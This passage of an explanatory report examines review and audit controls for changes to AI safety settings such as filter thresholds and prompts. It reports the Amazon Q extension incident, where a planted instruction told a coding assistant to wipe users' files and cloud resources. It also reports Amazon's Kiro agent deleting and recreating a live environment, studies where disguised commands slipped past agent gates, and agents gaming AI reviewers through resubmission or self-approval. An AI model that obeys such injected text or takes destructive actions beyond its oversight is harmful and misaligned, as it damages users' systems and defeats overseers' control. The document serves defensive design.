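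In some sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. Each chose separately, and if they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even then, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

In Schikora's bribery experiment, 25% of the possible deals succeeded when one official decided alone. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, each going along with a quarter of the deals, about 6% would have succeeded. Even officials who always thought alike would have reached only 25%, so correlation can't explain the higher rates, and having a partner must have changed what people did. Schikora's analysis of the messages suggests that the officials persuaded each other to pursue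 profit and that arguments about the public were crowded out.

The game differs from a company in that both officials profited from the bribe, they chatted anonymously, and nobody could report anyone. An approver who gets nothing from the author's bribe and can report it should be harder to persuade. The experiment is a better model of an approver who shares the author's interests.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Both experiments' results can hold, since a pair deciding whether to offer money is in a different position from a pair that has just received some. Schikora's experiment is closer to the situation of a developer's support staff, like the agents bribed at Coinbase.

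*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied lying about die rolls. Player A rolled in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, then rolled in private and reported too. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither got anything. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but the 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time, so they also lied, but less than the pairs did.

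Player B resembles an approver, because the pair gets paid only if B reports the same number as A. Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds. B players seem to have taken cues from their partners. All five whose partner claimed a six every time reported a match in every round, compared with five of the other 15.

When B received one euro whatever happened, matches fell from 16.3 to 8.3 per 20 rounds. That was still more than twice the honest number, so some people lied purely to help their partner. Giving A the fixed pay instead had nearly the same effect. Results were similar when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main experiment in Britain, and changed little when the stakes doubled. In a 2017 replication, *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues emphasised how much context matters in such experiments.

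Companies often accidentally create incentives like those in Weisel and Shalvi's main game. If the engineer and the approver both get a bonus when a feature launches on time, both gain from a lenient review. An approver's pay shouldn't depend on whether the change ships. The experiment suggests that removing this incentive would reduce the problem, though not remove it.

### Boards outside the team

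DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has found little support for using a change-advisory board when colleagues are too close to the author. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) drew on almost 1,000 survey responses and concluded that heavyweight approval, such as by a board, harms both speed and stability. A process that everyone clearly understood was associated with better speed and stability and less burnout. According to a passage of the report quoted by Redgate, a database software company, DORA also found no evidence linking more formal approval to fewer failed changes.

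DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and large batches are riskier. This is plausible because if the pharmacy's board met monthly, ten threshold changes might go live on the same day, and the team would struggle to tell which one had caused a problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o update went wrong partly because several changes that had looked fine separately were harmful together.

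But DORA's evidence is weaker than its wording. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, the approval question rests on statements such as "Production changes must be approved by an external body". The same person typically describes both the approval process and the failure rate, and may remember either badly. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a company may set up a board because its changes keep failing, and its answers would then make boards look useless. A survey can show that boards and slow delivery go together, but showing that one causes the other would take an experiment, or at least data from before and after companies introduced boards.

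Defenders of boards have other good replies. The survey statement groups boards with managers' sign-offs, and the two can be very different. In some organisations, according to New Relic's *Revisiting DORA Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a board is two or three senior engineers, who may well know more than the teammates of the person making the change. A board also sees what several teams are planning. At Anthropic, unrelated experiments made a bug in Claude Code harder to find, and someone who knew about all of them might have found it sooner.

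The most important objection to applying DORA's finding to safety settings is that a loosened filter would count as a successful change. A failed change is usually one that breaks something or that the team has to undo, and a loosened filter breaks nothing. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a board would catch such a change.

Regulations don't usually require a review board for ordinary edits. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a common requirement is only that someone other than the author approves the change. A colleague on the safety team can do that. It makes more sense to keep a board for rare decisions, such as removing a classifier.

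### Why more approvers can mean less security

Organisations often respond to a failed check by adding another person. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. One cause can defeat several protections at once, for example when an added guard is working for the thieves. Guards may shirk because they expect others to be alert. And people who feel better protected may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

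There is suggestive evidence that adding guards can backfire. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn mentions interviews suggesting that harmful side effects appeared at some American nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security. He also points out that Sagan's arguments don't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards, but show that the number has to be worked out carefully.

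A thief needs only one corrupt guard to open a gate, but if a change requires three approvals, any one honest approver can stop it. Requiring more approvals therefore makes bribery harder, although it probably encourages shirking.

Letting more people approve changes, while still requiring only one approval, is much riskier. If the pharmacy allows 30 engineers to approve threshold changes, and each would approve a bad one 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them would approve it is about 96%. An author who can choose the approver, and who knows which colleagues don't read carefully, can nearly always get a bad change approved. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance of approval is 10%. Random choice takes almost no extra effort, but the list should include only people who understand the filter.

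### Making the second check worth its time

The medication trials suggest that an approver should form an opinion before seeing the author's. This is fairly easy for a threshold. The pharmacy's system could show the approver the labelled sample and ask which threshold she would choose before revealing the author's proposal. If she picks 0.55 and the author wants 0.8, they have a specific difference to discuss. Prompts are harder because there is no single number to choose, but she can read the chatbot's replies before the author's description of the edit.

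Independent checks take time, and ISMP recommends them only for a few high-risk tasks, after hospitals have considered barriers such as barcode scanning. For AI safety settings, they are best saved for edits that loosen a filter against serious harm. An approver who handles three such edits a month can check each one properly.

The reviewer also needs to know the subject. Checking independently didn't help the early-career nurses in the 2026 trial, and someone who has never read a self-harm conversation can't judge whether a 0.6 is worrying. A junior engineer can learn by reviewing alongside an experienced one, as long as only the experienced engineer's approval counts.

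Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. According to ISMP, a more experienced nurse in the sepsis simulation sometimes talked a less experienced one out of acting on a suspected error. A company can reduce this pressure by choosing approvers who don't report to the author of the change, and by requiring the author to take a refusal to a third person instead of arguing until the approver gives in.

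A company can also test its reviewers by planting faults. Every month or so, someone outside the team submits a deliberately bad threshold change, which the deployment program will block even if the approver accepts it. Reviewers should know that this happens. An approver who normally catches four faults in five will miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time, so three straight misses should lead the company to look at how reviews are done. With two reviewers and enough planted faults, the company can also estimate the correlation r between their misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 faults out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss about four of the same faults. If both miss the same 12, r is 0.5, and the second reviewer catches two-fifths of the faults the first one misses, when the company may have been counting on four-fifths.

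## Signed changes and tamper-evident logs: the Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025 an outsider put a harmful instruction into Amazon's Q Developer extension, and Amazon shipped it to users. The extension adds an AI coding assistant to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and the instruction told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. By Amazon's account, the outsider added it directly with a program's stolen login, and an automatic process released it. The change apparently never reached an approver, so a more careful one would have made no difference.

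### A login that could do too much

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses a build service to turn source code into finished software. The service held a token, a password for programs, that let it fetch the extension's code from the project's GitHub repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes this token as "inappropriately scoped". The build service needed to read the code, but the token also let anyone who had it commit new code. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explained that a flaw in the build service had exposed the token to the outsider.

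According to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, the outsider's code was in the repository on 13 July. It had been public there for four days when version 1.84.0, which included it, came out at 20:29 UTC on 17 July. The harmful version stayed current for about 31 and a half hours, until its replacement came out at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. The extension had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), but that total covers its whole history, and AWS's bulletins don't give the number of people who received 1.84.0.

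*CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the planted code ran when a user launched the extension, but a syntax error kept it from passing the instruction to the assistant. The entry rates the severity as medium. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "no customer resources were impacted". Corey Quinn, a writer on AWS whom The Stack quoted, objected that Amazon couldn't know this, because any traces would be on customers' own computers. Amazon is probably right, since its claim rests on the error in the code and not on reports from customers. But it was lucky that the code contained that error. The outsider told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the same access could have done much more damage.

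AWS revoked and replaced the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It also strengthened the build service. It advised customers to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary" and to stop automatically building code from contributors they don't trust.

AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, four days after the fix and on the same day as 404 Media's story. In the first version, which a news feed kept, AWS wrote only that someone had "attempted" a change and that no users were affected. Two days later it revised the text to admit that it had released the extension with the malicious code in it. The current page gives the date of the update but not the earlier wording, so a new reader can't see what changed. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, thought that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS had failed.

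Press reports disagreed with AWS about how the code got in. The outsider claimed to have submitted a pull request (a proposed change that a maintainer accepts or rejects) and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Quinn took this to mean that someone at Amazon had accepted the request. If so, better review might have helped. If AWS's version is right, the company needed rules that restrict programs' accounts as strictly as people's.

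AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirmed a related weakness, which researchers at the security firm Wiz found soon afterwards in four more of the company's public repositories. A filter meant to admit only trusted accounts to the build process was too loose, so an outsider could have gained administrator permissions. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. A build service often has more power over a repository than any single engineer, but companies rarely think of it as an author of changes.

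### Commits, signatures and branch rules

AWS's bulletin includes a hash, or fingerprint, of version 1.84.0 so that customers can recognise the file. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, also uses hashes to protect a project's history. Each commit, or saved set of changes, has an ID that is a hash of the files, the author's name, the message and the previous commit's ID.

The hypothetical pharmacy's repository has three commits. The first sets the self-harm threshold to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.8 and the third corrects a spelling mistake elsewhere. An engineer later rewrites the second commit to read 0.6. This changes the second commit's ID and also the third's, because the third commit includes the second's ID. A colleague who kept the third commit's old ID can tell that someone rewrote the history, but a person downloading the repository for the first time would see nothing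 wrong.

Hashes don't prove who wrote a commit, since Git accepts whatever author name is set on the author's computer. A signature is better evidence of authorship. The author's computer calculates it from the commit and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. GitHub can refuse unsigned commits on chosen branches, but organisations tend to treat signing as an extra. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* require a pull request and at least one approval but only recommend signed commits. Those priorities seem right, because a signature adds little safety to a change nobody else has read.

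Branch protection decides what must happen before a change enters an important branch, such as the one from which a company builds its releases. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, and a repository can refuse any change without an approval. But a company that ticks only that box leaves several ways around it, which GitHub's *About protected branches* describes along with the settings that close them:

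- An engineer could get approval for a threshold of 0.55 and then change the same request to 0.8. The repository should cancel approvals when the text changes, or require someone else to approve the latest version.
- Anyone with write permission can approve, including people who have never worked on the filter. The repository should require approval from a code owner, which here would be the safety team.
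- Anyone with write permission can also mark a test as passed. The repository should accept results only from the program that runs the tests.
- Administrators are exempt from all of these rules unless the company applies the rules to them too.

At Amazon, required approvals would normally have blocked the outsider's commit, but if the token had administrator rights, as the outsider claimed, the default settings would have let it through. The enforcement software can also have faults. GitHub (2023) announced that it had closed a gap that let people merge changes into a protected branch without an approved request.

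Matt Moore of Chainguard, a software security company, told The Stack that strong branch protection, mandatory signing or short-lived credentials might have made the attack impossible. Signing would have helped only if the signing key was stored separately from the build service's token, because an attacker who compromises a service holding both can steal both.

### A log that can prove what it contains

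To confirm that an old commit belongs to the current history, a program has to follow every link back to it from the latest commit. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, gives a much shorter proof. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specified such a log in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and noted that it would work for any data.

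Suppose the pharmacy's log has eight entries, one for each approved change to a safety setting.

1. The log hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
3. It does the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together into one root hash, signs the root and publishes it.

An auditor with a copy of entry 6 can check whether an eight-entry log contains it without seeing the other seven entries. The log sends her three hashes, H5, H78 and H1234. She hashes her copy to get H6 and combines it with H5 to get H56. She combines that with H78 to get H5678, and then with H1234 to get a root. If her root matches the published one, the log contains entry 6 exactly as she has it.

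Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so 16 entries need four hashes and a million need about 20, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The standard also requires adding one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has removed entries. Suppose she saved the root when the log had six entries, so it was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and it sends her a consistency proof made up of H1234, H56 and H78. She combines the first two and checks that the result matches the root she saved. Then she combines H56 with H78, combines the result with H1234, and checks that she gets the new root. If someone had deleted entry 3 in the meantime, H1234 would be different, and no set of hashes could pass both checks unless the hash function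 was broken. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

A log's operator can still cheat by keeping two versions, each consistent with itself, and showing one to engineers and the other to the auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this, but their standard leaves the remedy to other work. Readers can compare the roots they have received, since two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator is cheating. Outside parties can also check and sign each root. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft standard from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical rules, builds these countersignatures into website certificates and lets the outside parties keep their own copies of the log.

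### Source levels and the robot exception

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public set of requirements for showing how a piece of software was made. SLSA (2025) added four levels for source code in version 1.2, released that November. SLSA's *Source* defines these levels, which apply equally well to prompts and thresholds in a repository.

| Level | What the repository must do | What this gives the pharmacy |
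|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the files under version control | Every past threshold has its own ID |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and record who made each change, and when | Nobody can quietly delete the 0.8 |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously and keep evidence of it | Outsiders can check that the tests ran on every edit |
| 4 | Require two trusted people for every change to a protected branch | No engineer can change the threshold alone |

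At level 4, reviewers must approve the final version of the change, and their approval doesn't carry over if someone copies the text to another branch. They must also get a readable view of what will change. Rules count only while they are in force, so if an administrator switches off two-person review for an hour to push an urgent fix, the guarantee lapses and starts again from the next change made under the rule. This is a good model for emergency access because the gap stays on the record. The format for reporting a repository's level lists only levels 0 to 3, which is probably an oversight.

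SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-person review, for example a program that copies code between repositories. It requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. Amazon's build service shows how risky such an exemption can be, because it no longer met that requirement once an outsider could take its token. A company should therefore list its exempt robots and limit each one to the files it needs, so that the pharmacy's spelling checker, for example, can't change the threshold file.

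### Statements that a program can check

These levels depend on evidence that software can verify, and the open project in-toto provides a common format for it. Each signed in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and makes one claim about it, such as that a particular build service made it from a particular commit or that the safety tests passed. The project's maintainers have complained that people think in-toto is only a format, when it also defines how a verifier should check a series of statements (SLSA). A deployment program could refuse any prompt that lacks a required statement, much as Google's Binary Authorization does with programs.

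Sigstore, another open project, lets people and programs sign statements without keeping a long-term key. The signer proves its identity, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, signs, and has the signature entered in a public Merkle-tree log. In an automated build, the signer is the build process. An attacker who takes over that process can still sign as it while the access lasts, so Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) slightly overstates the benefit when it says that this leaves nothing to store and "nothing to leak".

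Red Hat applies this to the files that describe what an AI agent can do, and adds a second signature. The first signature shows which build process made the file, and the second shows that the file matches the program now serving it. This distinction matters for prompts because a company can sign and store one prompt while its servers use another.

Build records alone would not have helped Amazon's customers, because the planted code was in Amazon's own repository and Amazon's process built the release from it. A record showing that version 1.84.0 came from the right repository would have been accurate. Only evidence about the source code, such as a missing second approval, would have revealed the problem.

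### The full record of one prompt change

Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy edits the instruction that tells the chatbot to offer the crisis line number "when a customer seems at risk". She adds "or asks how much of a medicine would be dangerous". A full record of the change could look like this (the figures are invented).

| Part of the record | Content | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Text difference | One line removed and one added, with her reason | The author |
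| Author | Chatbot engineer, 10:04 AM | The author |
| Approver | Safety engineer, 1:30 PM, for this exact commit | The repository |
| Test results | Crisis line offered in 391 of 400 at-risk conversations, up from 372, and in 70 of 2,000 harmless ones, up from 40 | The test program |
| Deployment | 5% of servers at 3:00 PM, all of them by 5:00 PM | The deployment program |
| Live hash | Every server reports the hash of the prompt it is using, and all match the approved one | Each server |

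The author's key covers only the first two rows. If she could also sign the test results, she could in effect approve her own work. The results should include the model version tested, because the same sentence can have a different effect on the next version.

The last row needs the most thought because a service adds the date and the customer's question to each request, so a hash of the complete text changes every time and is useless for comparison. The server should hash everything else the model receives as instructions, as finally assembled by the code. When a code update brought back Grok's retired instructions in July 2025, a hash of the assembled instructions would have changed at about 11 PM with no approved prompt change to explain it, while a hash of the prompt file would have stayed the same all night.

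*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open system that does much of this for the documents, including prompts, that a company feeds to its AI agents. Each version of a document carries a hash of its content, author, time and place in the sequence. Editors and reviewers have separate roles. The system records which version of a document an agent reads, so an investigator can later reconstruct what the agent had read. The first author works for PromptOwl, a company in this business. The published experiments mostly test whether agents answer better when old versions are excluded, and don't test whether the records can be used to catch a dishonest insider. The system detects tampering but doesn't prevent it.

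### Good signatures on bad changes

A valid signature on a threshold of 0.8 proves that someone with the key signed it, not that 0.8 is safe. Signatures made with a stolen key are just as valid as the owner's. The pharmacy can limit the damage by keeping keys on physical devices that require a touch to sign, and by letting each key sign changes to only a few files.

A Git tag is a label, such as "v2.1", that points to a commit, and someone with enough permission can usually move it to another commit. In March 2025 attackers moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 20,000 projects used in their automated builds, to malicious code. Projects that loaded the component by tag got the new code, while those that loaded it by hash were safe. SLSA requires repositories that support tags to stop people from moving or deleting them. The pharmacy's servers should load their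 prompt by hash, because anyone able to move a label like "approved" could point it to a different prompt.

The hardest case for all these controls is a trusted person who turns out to be hostile. XZ Utils, a compression tool in nearly every version of Linux, had a single unpaid maintainer for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the tired maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer too. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a genuine signature and a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner access to a great many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March because logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. By then it had reached only early versions of a few Linux systems.

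Provenance would have caught part of the XZ Utils attack. Some of the malicious code was only in the release files, not the public repository, so a build service working from the repository would have left it out. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test data. Two-person review might have helped, but one of the project's two active maintainers was the attacker. A company is better off because it knows who its employees are, pays them and can choose approvers from another team. But an attack this patient should still worry any AI developer. Someone who wanted to loosen a weapons filter could spend two years as a good colleague first, and the approvals would all come from people who had reason to trust them.

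### Secret prompts, readable logs

Hash chains and Merkle trees detect tampering only if someone keeps an old root and later checks the log against it. If the safety team runs the log, stores the roots and does the checking, it can replace the log and the roots together. Someone outside the team has to hold the roots and have time to check the log against them. An outside copy helped in Amazon's case. After the attacker's GitHub posts disappeared, Zenity Labs found them in GH Archive, an independent record of public GitHub activity. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, asked through The Stack what else AWS had asked GitHub to delete, how long its repositories had been exposed and what permissions the token had. Deleting an attacker's posts can be reasonable. SLSA would allow removals from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends requiring a second trusted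 person when an administrator makes one.

The easiest way to get outside readers is to publish the settings, as xAI does with many of Grok's prompts. Publishing a prompt also makes it harder to hide a sentence that protects the owner. Developers' two main reasons for keeping prompts private are that competitors could copy them and that attackers could use them to find a way around the rules. The second reason is stronger for thresholds and detection rules than for prompts, which users often manage to extract anyway, as someone did with ChatGPT's in April 2025. A spammer who knows that a filter acts at 0.8 can adjust a message until it scores 0.79, but one who has to guess needs many attempts, which may be noticeable.

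A company can commit to a setting publicly while keeping it secret by publishing the root of its log every day and giving the entries only to an auditor. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The company should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and give that number only to the auditor. Months later, when the entries are no longer useful to attackers, the company can publish them with their random numbers so that readers can check them against the old roots.

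Publishing the live hash next to a public prompt would also let outsiders check whether the published text is the one in use, provided the company is honest. A dishonest company could program its servers to report the approved hash while running something else, so an auditor needs access to the servers or the reporting code. Even then, the auditor would have to compare the hash with real conversations from time to time, including some the auditor started without telling the company.

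## AI agents as authors and reviewers: Amazon's outages and new sign-off rules

In December 2025, five months after someone planted an instruction in its Q Developer extension, Amazon had an outage that began when engineers let an AI agent change a live system. Two-person review relies on one person writing a change and another reviewing it. When an agent writes the change, it is less clear who the author is, and if a second agent reviews it, there may be no human reviewer.

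### The December interruption

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that AWS launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper put the interruption at 13 hours, a figure repeated in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, and counted at least two such outages. The tools involved were Kiro and Amazon Q Developer, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

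Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers in both cases didn't need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event had affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the newspaper that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

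The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since in both an agent acted with an engineer's permissions, which were too wide. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer will often ask a colleague before deleting a live system, and an agent that already has permission might not. Kiro's request for authorisation isn't a second review, because it goes to the engineer who gave it the task. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, the control that press reports had described as missing.

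The details of the second outage remain unclear. Amazon first told the newspaper that it hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected an internal system.

### What Amazon changed in March

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that line before the meeting.

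*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Fortune (2026) also reported that he planned such a rule. Amazon wrote in a post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The post also describes the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

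NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Such a rule would apply based on the system being changed, whether or not AI helped write the change. Amazon could therefore tighten approvals and still truthfully deny having a special rule for people who use AI.

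Sorting changes by system also seems better than sorting them by whether AI assisted. A rule for AI-assisted changes relies on engineers to declare the assistance, and it soon covers nearly every change. It could also miss an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand, which seems to be what happened in Amazon's one admitted case. A senior reviewer would have caught that mistake only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

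### More changes than people can read

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure how much of that code a person read before the merge.

If five engineers each finish two changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, everyone spends half an hour a day on reviews. If agents raise output to ten changes each, that rises to two and a half hours. If three of the five are junior and only the two senior engineers may approve their changes, each senior engineer spends nearly four hours a day on those alone, and some reviewers will start to skim.

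In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports a similar view from Amazon's top security engineer, who says that humans are "not terribly consistent" and that having them approve an AI system's actions one by one becomes unreliable with repetition. This is compatible with Amazon's mandatory peer review, since a person can carefully review a few requests for production access but not hundreds of small actions.

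*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that the company's revised guidelines for software engineers emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. An engineer whose manager counts AI use has a reason to send reviewers more agent-written changes, so the new emphasis should reduce the number of these changes a little.

### Who counts as the author

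At the hypothetical pharmacy, an engineer asks an agent to reduce false refusals. The agent raises the self-harm threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and opens a pull request under its own account. The engineer approves it, so the repository records two accounts even though only one person was involved.

GitHub closed this gap for its Copilot agent when it launched the agent in 2025. The person who asks Copilot for a change can't give the approval that the repository requires. GitHub can enforce this because it knows who made the request. If the pharmacy builds its own agent and gives it an ordinary account, the repository can't link the agent's work to the engineer who requested it, so the pharmacy has to record that link itself.

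Formal rules have the same weakness. For a system like ContextNest, in which Sulpovar and colleagues separate editors from reviewers, the simplest formal rule is that publisher(v) ≠ author(v) for every version v. The pharmacy's engineer satisfies this rule because the agent wrote the change and she published it, but she would also satisfy it if one of her agents wrote the change and another published it.

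A stronger rule would list everyone who asked for, wrote or steered the change, and require an approver who isn't on the list and doesn't control an account on it. An agent that runs on a schedule has no requester, so its owner should count as one. Even this rule would allow two engineers to approve each other's agent-written changes without reading them.

### Separating the agent from the power to act

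Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, puts four roles between an agent and the computer it works on:

1. A planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file.
2. A policy gate, which is an ordinary program with 17 fixed rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
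4. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases. The hardest were attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual way. Of these, 117 could run. Another 54 cases were normal work.

| Set-up | Disguised attacks that got through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
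| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles helped a great deal but still let 30.8% of the attacks through. The sandbox, here an operating-system limit on which files a program can change, accounts for the whole fall from that figure to 7.7%. It also caused the refusals, because it blocked work in some folders that the gate permitted. Aligning the two lists of permitted folders more closely should prevent some of these refusals.

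Jing also tried simply instructing three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, and between 90% and 100% of the disguised attacks succeeded. This measure is harsh because Jing counted a model as having gone ahead even if it asked for confirmation as instructed, assuming that an unattended agent would grant its own request. The figures therefore describe agents that nobody is watching, and Jing counted the gate's own questions against it in the same way.

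The most useful lesson for safety settings is that an approval should cover one exact file and work only once. In Jing's first version, the gate approved a description of the action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. In two of seven tests of this swap, a decoy file actually disappeared. Jing then tied each approval to a hash of the file and made it valid for one use. Without the single-use rule, an agent could get approval to loosen the pharmacy's filter for a short test and reuse that approval a month later.

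Testing found four defects in the system that design review had missed. One was an error in the code that made the gate refuse certain requests automatically, so a broken part made the system look stricter. The log also lost 9.7% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did, until Jing added a lock. A company that runs many agents should check its own logs for this problem, because an auditor won't notice entries that were never recorded.

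The study is a preprint by one researcher, who built both the defence and the attacks and ran them on one Windows computer. It excludes agents that cooperate to get around the rules. According to an industry analysis Jing cites, agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by passing them through one another.

### Whether two copies of a model are two reviewers

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a panel of AI reviewers for changes that agents make to cloud systems. The agent submits the change with its supporting evidence. A program then selects reviewers that use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each reviewer works in a sandbox without write access and signs its vote, and reviewers in critical roles can veto the change. Before making the change, a separate gate recalculates which reviewers the program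 should have chosen, so the agent can't pick lenient ones.

He and Yu ran the system on invented changes, including 120 unsafe ones that they tried five times each.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The author's own model | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

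The panel of copies did no better than an agent reviewing its own work. Some of the mixed panel's advantage may come from stronger reviewers, because it could draw on two frontier models, while every copy was a compact model.

A simulation by He and Yu gives better evidence on copies. They resampled the reviewers' votes while varying r, the correlation between reviewers' errors, which also measures how often two human reviewers miss the same fault. The panel of copies approved 4.9% of unsafe changes when errors were unrelated and 21.0% when they were fully shared. It also approved 21.0% in the main test, which suggests that the copies behaved almost like a single reviewer, though the simulation didn't count shared mistakes directly. The mixed panel's rate rose from 0.1% to 8.4%, so it also depends on its members making different mistakes.

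The 0.3% amounts to about two approvals in 600 trials, and it comes from scenarios that He and Yu generated from templates and labelled themselves. Both work at OpenKedge, the project whose framework they tested. They estimated the correlations from 100 practice scenarios, only 30 of them unsafe. A reviewer that misses 10% of unsafe changes would miss three of those 30, too few to show whether another reviewer makes the same mistakes. Still, the system sensibly assumes, without evidence to the contrary, that reviewers from one model family share their errors, up to full correlation.

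Copies of the same model sometimes disagree. Jing gave three models the same cases five times each, at the setting that should make their answers most repeatable, and the five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases. Because of this variation, an agent could get a bad change approved by resubmitting it. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad change 10% of the time at random, an agent that submits it up to five times has a 41% chance of getting it through. The system should record each refusal and send a second attempt to a person.

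Two copies of one model should therefore count as one reviewer. A model from another developer may count as a second reviewer, but the company should first plant faults and measure how many of them both models miss.

### Whether AI review can replace a person

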